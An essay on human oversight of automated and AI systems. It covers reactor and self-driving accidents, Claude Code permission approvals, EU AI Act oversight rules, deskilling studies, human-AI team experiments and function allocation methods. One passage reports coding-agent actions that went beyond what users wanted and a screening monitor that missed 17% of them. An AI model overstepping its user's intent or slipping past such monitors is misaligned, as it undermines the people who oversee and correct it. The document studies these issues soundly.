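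One of Elish's main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to release pressure, both as designed, but the valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position.

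The operators had no gauge that showed the water level in the reactor directly. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They thought there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems at the plant, but its report also said that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. Elish does not deny that the operators made matters worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room without the gauge and the managers who had known for weeks about the blocked pipe and kept the reactor running. The term "human error" came to cover only the errors of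 whoever was on shift, although the designers and managers had made errors too.

Kroll and colleagues apply the term "moral crumple zone" to Vasquez, and Elish opens with the Tempe crash. The crash is a less clear case than Three Mile Island, where the operators acted on misleading information. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal, and according to the NTSB she could probably have prevented Herzberg's death by looking up. But she had little control over the conditions of her job, such as working alone and receiving no warning until it was too late. It seems reasonable to hold her responsible for using her phone and Uber responsible for those conditions. The moral crumple zone is visible in the outcome, since only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

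### Approving what AI agents do

Programmers who use AI agents now do a version of Vasquez's job, usually with less at stake. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, normally asks the user for permission before many of these actions. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests.

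That figure shows how monotonous the task is, and Bainbridge expected attention to fail under monotony. It does not by itself show that users are careless, because most of the requests may well be harmless. Users who approve 93% of requests refuse 70 out of every 1,000. If 10 of those 1,000 would cause damage, the 70 refusals could include all of them or none.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached about 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

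Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, and simple complacency is a less convincing explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But part of the increase may be automatic, because someone who no longer refuses actions in advance can only object by interrupting. People who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Above all, a count of interruptions does not measure how many harmful actions users missed.

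Anthropic responded to the 93% figure by offering a mode in which another model screens the agent's actions. In Anthropic's tests, this model missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the same actions a user who approves nearly everything would have caught.

### Measured loss of skill

Some of the best evidence that people's skills fade when AI helps them comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations that experienced doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced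 AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

Bainbridge's argument predicts this effect in people who return to manual work, and it appeared within about three months. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer growths or busier doctors. The study also does not show that patients were worse off overall, because the AI may have helped doctors find more growths when they used it.

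In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested Bainbridge's other worry, about people who never acquire the skill. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, either with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The programmers with the assistant had not worked significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a person needs to supervise a coding agent. Participants who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had mostly let it write the code. The experiment covered a single short session, so it cannot show whether the gap would last.

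### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applications, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy. Developers can build these measures into the product or specify them for the organisation using it to carry out.

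Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

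These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety rules. Even in Europe, Article 14 would not have directly covered Uber's test car, because the EU regulates motor vehicles separately.

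*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies may then do harm, because a government can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and that official can be blamed when the algorithm makes a bad decision. Bainbridge's argument suggests that the provision on automation bias will not help much by itself. Vasquez had three weeks of training, which covered the software's limitations, but knowing that one's attention may lapse is not enough to prevent it.

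Defenders can reply that Article 14 requires oversight that works, so a company cannot comply merely by putting an employee in front of a screen. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four things the person needs: the power to change what happens, enough information about the situation, control over their own conduct, and suitable intentions. Vasquez had the power to brake, but the software gave her no information about the emergency until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also done little to help her maintain the self-control the job required. According to press reports cited by Macrae, Uber's operators had no authority to halt testing if they thought the cars were unsafe.

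Uber's changes after the crash show what designing for these needs can involve. It put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept the Volvo's own braking switched on and reduced the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, an operator who first sees a pedestrian 350 feet away has more than nine seconds before reaching them, compared with a little over five at the speed Vasquez's car was travelling. The NTSB thought the changes to staffing and monitoring began to address the problem. Since Uber was by then testing on a one-mile loop, its later record would provide little evidence of how well they worked.

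Such changes are possible only where a supervisor can be given enough time. If a machine acts faster than anyone can judge its actions, better training will not make the supervisor effective, and the designer has to slow the machine down or build the safeguard into it. Green proposes requiring government agencies to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before adopting it. One way to get that evidence is to insert known errors among the real cases and count how many the overseers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fictional weapons to their X-ray screens. Article 14 does not itself prescribe such a test.

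## How people and AI perform together

Planting known errors in the work a supervisor checks tests the person and the machine together. Many experiments also do this, usually by giving an AI tool to some people and not to others. The more informative ones also test the tool by itself. They offer fairly direct evidence on the design claim that a system performs worse when its designers treat people as peripheral.

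### Asking a chatbot for medical advice

Language models now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, and health services are considering them as a first point of contact for patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people get that medical knowledge when they ask the models for it, in a trial of 1,298 UK adults led from Oxford University.

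Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers.

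When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group, who did not use the models, chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

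Users did not always give the models all the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of that information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of all the conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario.

The larger loss came after the model had answered. Less than 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition, so in about half of the conversations where the model had named one, the user left it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were on the lists, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two users described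 the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

Developers who test models without users would have missed most of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did.

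Blaming the users for spoiling good answers would be unfair. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that patients bring vague, minimised or misframed worries, whereas tests usually start from a problem somebody has already put into usable form. The models scored 94.9% on the easier of the two tasks. The participants were also healthy people acting out a scenario, and all three models are now old. A newer model that asks about missing symptoms and then gives one clear recommendation might recover much of both losses. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether their users will.

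### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments measured different things, the paper converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. On a test where the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

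People working with AI did better than people working without it, by a *g* of 0.64, or 6.4 points on such a test. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by a *g* of 0.23, or 2.3 points.

The right comparison depends on the available options. If the law requires a doctor to make a decision, a hospital only needs to know whether its doctors decide better with AI. A company that could also hand the whole task to the machine needs to know whether the person and machine together do better than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding standard, because it assumes somebody knows in advance whether the person or the machine will do better. It is also slightly unfair to the combination, since whichever of the two scored higher in an experiment may have done so partly by luck.

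The combinations showed performance losses on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and gains on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, so the overall average mostly reflects those tasks.

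The same researchers have since automated the whole procedure. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents look for new papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers, while people check small samples. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, very few of which were in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the two together again did worse than the better of them alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduces this gap to 0.20. Generative AI has therefore not closed the gap, at least in peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to use models that are a year or more old by publication.

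Only 171 of the 1,955 results, less than 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Many researchers who study users never record how the model performs alone, so they cannot tell whether the users added anything. Many AI researchers have the opposite gap because they test models without users.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis rather than a proven cause, because the experiments that divided tasks this way may have differed from the rest in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, explanations of the AI's answers made no detectable difference, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains for the people using it.

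### When a person overrules the machine

In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. That person improves on the AI only if they are right more often than it is in the cases where they overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks.

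| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | At least one of them right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows the score of someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's. It is calculated from the two solo scores, assuming that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. In both tasks, such a person could have scored far higher than either the AI or the unaided human. Participants came close to that score with the birds, but with the hotel reviews they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

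Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The pooled results fit this explanation. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Professional training does not remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians, whose work included skin complaints, on 16 cases each. Their invitation did not mention that the model's answer or its citations would be wrong in some cases. The physicians were more accurate with the model's help, but they also relied on it when they should not have, much as supervisors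 of automated machines do.

### A machine that outscores doctors

The strongest evidence against keeping a person in every decision comes from machines that far outperform the people they would assist. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system of cooperating AI agents that starts from a patient's first complaint, asks questions, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The system also chose tests that would have cost between a third and half as much.

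Suppose one of these physicians reviewed the system's diagnoses of the difficult cases and replaced a tenth of them with their own, but was no better than chance at picking which ones to replace. Accuracy would fall from 83% to about 78%. To improve accuracy, the physician would have to be right more than 83% of the time in the cases they changed, or be skilled at spotting the system's mistakes, and a hospital would need to check for either before assuming it.

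The comparison does favour the AI, because Microsoft did not include the specialists or whole teams who usually handle such difficult cases, as UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes. The answer key for the emergency cases was also imperfect. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the diagnosis in 13. But these faults are unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points on one set of cases and 33 on the other. Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the difficult cases, and MAI-DxO's way of organising the agents added only about four points. TechSpot's *A Harvard study shows AI model can outperform physicians* reports that an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians in a separate study of real emergency records by researchers at Harvard and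 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

MAI-DxO also partly solves the first problem in the Oxford trial, because it asks for information instead of waiting for the patient to offer it. However, it put its questions to a program that answered in writing from the case file and could make up a plausible result if the file did not contain one. Such a program does not forget a symptom or play it down out of embarrassment. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients did far better than real people, and their results did not show where real people would fail.

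Microsoft and Beth Israel plan a study in which consenting patients will talk to the system directly, and researchers will compare its conclusions with those of independent physicians. The study should show whether the questioning works with real patients, but not what happens when a physician sees the system's diagnosis on screen and must decide whether to follow it. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, similarly thought that the model in the Harvard study might be ready for use, but that nobody yet knew how to fit it into clinical work in a way that improves care.

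### AI tutors in the classroom

Schools are a test case in which the person cannot be removed from the system, because the purpose is for the student to learn. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 found quite different effects.

The most successful trial took place in Sierra Leone and tested Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini meant to teach rather than just answer. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Teachers in the chosen classrooms were to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, or about 12 hours, while the other classes carried on as usual. Students in the Gemini classrooms finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, and 69% of them used it. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, adds that the students came from 12 schools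 in Port Loko District.

Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates the average gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This implies that students there typically progress by only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, which helps explain how 12 hours of lessons could match more than a year of progress. Google was testing its own product. The trial compared a teacher using Gemini with a teacher giving ordinary lessons, so it cannot show what Gemini would have achieved without the teacher.

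*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly chosen students practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, during their daily remedial maths sessions. The site included Khanmigo, an AI tutor designed to coach students without giving them the answers, and students largely decided whether to use it. The paper reports that maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as in earlier research on Khan Academy without AI.

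Students seldom opened the tutor, and when they did, they rarely discussed mathematics with it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way". Other products have also been used less than intended. LA School Report describes an AI tutoring programme that students used for about two minutes a week in one district and about five in another, although they were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions.

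Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, is more hopeful. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he prefers the estimate for students who take an active part for a full year, which is 0.14 standard deviations. That is a reasonable estimate of how much the website can help students who use it. A school deciding whether to buy it needs the lower figure, because some of its students will be reluctant to use it. Neither figure is strong evidence for the AI tutor, since the students were also getting ordinary practice on the site.

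In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course at a US university in a trial with 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. The students may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, as some of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did with their assistant, but the lower grades alone don't confirm this.

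The trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee differed in their software, their students, their length and what the students would otherwise have been doing, so the teachers may not be the only reason the results differed. A cleaner test would keep the software the same and change only the support around it. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal did this in 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*. All of the schools had Khan Academy. The researchers tested whether supervised support in school would improve how students used it and what they learned, and found large gains. The trial studied learning software rather than an AI tutor, but it is some of the best evidence that the same technology can produce very different results depending on what the adults around it do.

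### More code, few more releases

An AI tool can make one person much faster but help the organisation far less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not increase by as much as either.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time spent on a release, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes 77% as long as before, and the team can publish 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could publish only 56% more. This is an illustration, not a finding, because the 36% was chosen to fit the result. Programmers may also have put more code into each release,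 or written code nobody needed.

Something similar happened in the longwall mines, where a machine cut the coal but men still had to shovel it. A company that wants more releases may gain more from changing how its staff review code than from a better coding model. The company would not learn this by testing the model, or even by testing one programmer using it.

### Which version of the design claim survives

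Involving people does not always make an AI system more accurate. Requiring a human decision would have made the results worse for the hotel reviews, the X-rays, and the average decision task in which the machine was stronger. There can still be other good reasons to keep a person in charge, such as a patient's right to have someone answer for a decision.

The evidence does support a more modest claim, that a machine's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well it will perform in use, so designers have to study it together with the people who will use it. The Oxford trial is the clearest example, and the pooled experiments also support it. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments, and the rest was chance variation from testing a limited number of people. A hospital or school cannot tell from an average of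 such varied experiments what to expect from its own staff.

The results are partly predictable. If the machine is known to perform clearly better alone than the person does, giving the person the final say can be expected to worsen the result somewhat, though how much depends on the arrangement. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, call successfully combining human and machine abilities "an empirical achievement" that depends on how people interpret the machine, divide the tasks and decide when to rely on it.

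There is less evidence that designing around people from the start produces a better system. Most of these experiments compare people who have a tool with people who do not, and hardly any compare a version of a tool designed around its users with one that was not. The trial in Uttar Pradesh comes closest, but it changed the support schools received, not the software. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their combined result was a gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be a loss.

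## Dividing work between people and machines by design

Since the 1950s, engineers have had methods for function allocation, which means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Yet few experiments on people and AI assign each a separate part of the task in advance.

### Lists and levels

The best-known method comes from a report on American air traffic control. In *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, the psychologist Paul Fitts (1951) listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, drawing general conclusions from particular cases, and using judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly and with precise force, repeating routine work, storing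 information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to assign each task in a control tower to people or machines, depending on which did it better.

Sixty years later, de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found researchers still citing the list, despite the many methods proposed since. Software now recognises many patterns and recalls facts better than most people, but a designer can easily update the list by moving those entries to the machine column. It is harder to fix the habit of comparing people and machines one task at a time, which leaves out how the tasks fit together. The person gets whatever tasks the machine is worse at, which is the job made of leftovers that Bainbridge warned about.

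In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed a ten-level scale of automation. At the bottom, a person does everything. Around the middle, the computer recommends an action and carries it out if the person approves. Higher up, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the top it does the whole job alone. A programmer who approves each action of a coding agent works in the middle of this scale, and one who lets the agent run is near the top.

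The US Defense Science Board report that prompted the "myths" paper advised the Pentagon to stop debating such levels. A mission contains many functions, some of which run at the same time, and each can have its own division of labour. A Waymo car steers itself while it prompts a person to report whether a school bus's lights are flashing, so no single level describes it. Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels can't always be ranked, since a machine can be largely free from direction but have little ability to look after itself. They also think the levels give designers too little help in deciding what to build.

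These objections are weaker against a scale that describes one function at a time. "A person must approve this payment" is a clear instruction. But a manager who treats every step up the scale as progress may spend money on the wrong thing. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A mistake could have had serious consequences, so a large team of engineers directed them in detail. More autonomy would not have reduced the engineers' work unless they had also come to trust it. Bradshaw and colleagues call this limited use of the rovers' abilities under-reliance, though it is hard to say that NASA was too cautious with machines nobody could go and repair.

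### The work that remains

Designers often expect automation to remove one task and leave the others unchanged. Bradshaw and colleagues, following earlier researchers, call this expectation the substitution myth.

Suppose a clerk at an online shop spends 400 minutes a day on 100 refund requests. Eighty are simple and take two minutes each, and the other 20 take 12 minutes each. The shop gives the simple ones to an AI agent, and the manager expects to save 160 minutes. But the agent exchanges messages with every customer first, and the clerk needs three minutes to read the messages for each difficult case it passes on. The clerk also spends 20 minutes a day checking a sample of the agent's decisions. The shop therefore saves 80 minutes, half of what the manager expected. The clerk now deals with difficult cases all day, and sees fewer ordinary refunds to compare an odd one against.

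The remaining work may need different skills as well as more time. Someone who buys a household robot no longer does the chore but has to set the robot's goals, watch its progress and step in when it goes wrong. Bradshaw and colleagues note that this extra work often comes at a bad moment, and that people need new kinds of feedback once they no longer do the task themselves. They also cite David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use any improvement to demand more or faster work. In the shop, the manager might use the clerk's spare 80 minutes for five more difficult cases a day.

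However, the paper's table of hoped-for benefits and actual experience contains no measurements, so it cannot show how often the problems outweigh the gains. The shop still saves, though less than its manager expected. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to minimise human involvement in some factory jobs. In 2013 they also expected even the best machines to remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future, which general-purpose AI models have since made less plausible. Their point about the work left to people does not depend on that expectation, as long as some human work remains.

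### Interdependence analysis

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, made interdependence central to design, meaning the ways people and machines need each other's information, help or direction while they work. (This is Matthew Johnson, a robotics researcher in Florida, not the Deborah Johnson who helped name sociotechnical blindness.) Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, set out a procedure for designing around interdependence.

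The designer first breaks the job into tasks and lists the knowledge, skills and senses that each one requires. For each task, the designer names one party to perform it and rates whether that party could do it alone reliably, less than reliably, only in part, or not at all. Next, the designer rates whether the other parties could make the task quicker, make it more reliable, provide help that it requires, or not help at all. The designer then swaps the roles and repeats the ratings, because a person who supports the machine in one arrangement might do the task with the machine's support in another.

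Johnson and colleagues call a dependence "hard" if the task cannot go ahead without help, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to lift a heavier load. A dependence is "soft" if the help is useful but optional, such as a warning that it has started to rain. Designers who look only for what the machine cannot do will miss the soft dependences.

Once the designer has chosen which kinds of help to support, the last step is to work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. Johnson and colleagues cite a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis that could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. When in doubt, it sent a picture to a person's handheld device with a yes-or-no question. The person had to be able to see the obstacle, and the robot had to ask before going on and then act on the answer. Waymo's remote assistance works in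 much the same way. The procedure helps a designer plan for such questions, but it cannot guarantee correct answers, as the school bus incident in Austin showed.

Each solution can also create new needs, so the designer has to recheck the ratings after every change. For example, a guide dog helps a blind person find the way, but the person now has to control where the dog goes.

The table below applies the procedure to the shop. The agent may pay refunds of up to £200 and works with a human clerk.

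| Task | Agent alone | Clerk's help | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | Reliable | None needed | – | – | – |
| Apply the refund policy | Reliable except in odd cases | Improves reliability | Clerk sees the rule and facts the agent used | Clerk knows which cases the agent will pass on | Clerk can change the decision |
| Judge a claim of damage | Unreliable | Improves reliability, by asking the warehouse | Clerk sees the customer's photos and messages | Agent knows when to expect an answer | Clerk's finding settles what the agent does next |
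| Approve more than £200 | Not allowed | Essential | Agent sees what the clerk has promised the customer | Clerk knows the agent will not pay first | Clerk can approve, refuse or offer part |
| Send the money | Reliable | Can stop a mistake | Clerk sees payments that are waiting | Clerk knows how long they will wait | Clerk can stop a payment |

A pure automation plan might be a single sentence: the agent pays valid claims up to £200 and passes the rest to a person. Engineers would connect the agent to the orders, the policy and the payment system, and set up a queue for the clerk. They could easily leave out the reasons and facts behind each case, so that the clerk has to start again. They might also give the agent no access to the clerk's phone notes, so that it could refuse a refund the clerk had promised an hour earlier. And if the clerk could only take over a whole case, they would have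 to finish it by hand just to add one fact from the warehouse. The clerk needs a way to enter that fact and let the agent carry on.

Designers who look only for the agent's weaknesses would miss the requirement that it also help the person it works with. For example, while a clerk considers a large refund, the agent could point out that the customer has already had half the money back. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) includes both offering and requesting help among the most important issues in designing work between people and software agents.

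The ratings are guesses until somebody tests them. Rating a person as "improves reliability" is risky because people who overrule a machine that performs better than they do tend to make the results worse. The shop could test the clerk on old damage claims with known outcomes to see whether the clerk judges them better than the agent does.

Help also takes time. Suppose one in 500 of the agent's 80 daily payments is wrong, and a clerk who looks at each for 15 seconds catches half of the mistakes. The clerk would spend 20 minutes a day checking and catch one mistake about every 12 or 13 working days, so each wrong refund caught would take more than four hours of work. The shop would do better to keep the stop button for payments that someone has a reason to doubt. Johnson and colleagues expect their table to help designers decide where support is worth having, but say they do not directly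 address how to control the overhead of working together.

### A trial in a robot contest

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in a computer simulation. Each team remotely operated the same humanoid robot. The robot had to walk over mud, hills and debris; connect a hose to a tap and turn a valve; and get into a car, drive it and get out. Each task came in five versions with a 30-minute limit. Signals took at least half a second to arrive, and DARPA limited how much data teams could send, to encourage them to make the robot autonomous. Johnson's team chose to accept a penalty for sending more.

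The ratings helped the team decide what to build. Because of the delay, an operator could do little to keep the robot balanced, so the engineers put a lot of work into the walking software. A person could easily recognise the hose, so they wrote no software to detect it and let the operator mark its position on the screen. Neither the operator nor the software was fully reliable at placing the robot's hand, so the engineers supported both methods.

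The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful sequence of movements as a script and having the robot replay it. The robot could not detect whether it had hold of the hose, and the operator had no chance to check. After many failures, the engineers let the operator see each step in advance, and later also change, repeat or skip it. In the five hose runs of the contest, the team used 50 such scripts. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all of them.

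The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and only 1% by moving individual joints, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without the joint commands. A designer who judged controls by how often people used them might have removed the one for individual joints.

The team came first of 26, with 52 of 60 possible points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39 and MIT third with 34. This comparison is fairer than most between engineering teams because everyone had the same robot and tasks, but it is still weak evidence for the method. The teams differed in skill and software, the winners had invented the method they were reporting on, and Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. The account of the scripts is more informative because the same team tried automation with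 and without a role for the operator, although the engineers had gained experience by the time they built the later version.

### High automation with high human control

The ten-level scale implies that people lose control as automation increases. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected this in 2020 and proposed treating automation and human control as two separate scales, so that a design can be high on both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while its owner decides what to photograph and when. The final version of the robot's scripts also fits his proposal, because the robot did much more by itself than under manual control and the operator could still do much more than watch a recording play.

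Emergency braking is a harder case because software that waits for a person to act brakes too late. Uber built a one-second delay into its software, partly to preserve human control. In Tempe, that delay used up the only time in which the software might have stopped the car before it hit Elaine Herzberg.

Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags, have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, and wants people to control them through careful design, testing and review of failures. That is sensible, but it gives the control to engineers and regulators, and the driver has none when the airbag fires. High automation and high control are easiest to combine when the person and the machine decide different things, as with the camera, or when there is time to wait. The shop, for example, can hold each refund for an hour so that the clerk can stop a wrong one, but every customer then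 gets the money an hour later.

Shneiderman also objects to designing AI as a teammate. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports the concern that people could lose oversight and control this way, but accepts collaboration with AI if people lead it and keep the final authority. Johnson and colleagues, however, want robots to be teammates. The disagreement changes little in the table for the refund agent, because both sides would let the clerk stop a payment. It would matter more if the shop wanted an agent that could refuse the clerk's instructions.

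### What the guidelines would change

Designers can also choose from many lists of principles. In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) compares eight sociotechnical rules of thumb with the advice in 18 publications about human-centred AI, an approach that starts from human needs, abilities and control. The advice falls into eight groups: transparency, autonomy, fairness, privacy, accountability, safety, well-being, and variance, which includes showing users several possible outputs. Herrmann's search ended in 2024, so the comparison leaves out later work on AI agents.

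The lists overlap a good deal but tend to lead to solutions in different places. The difference might look like this for the shop's designer on Monday morning.

| Concern | Guidelines for human-centred AI | Sociotechnical principles |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a refusal | Show the agent's reasons on the screen | Also name a colleague who can explain them, and give that person time to do it |
| Keeping control | Add a stop button | Let staff pause one kind of refund, and tell everyone the pause affects |
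| Fairness | Compare refusal rates for different groups of customers | Share out the difficult cases among the staff |
| After the launch | Check the agent's accuracy | Let staff change which tasks they give to the agent |

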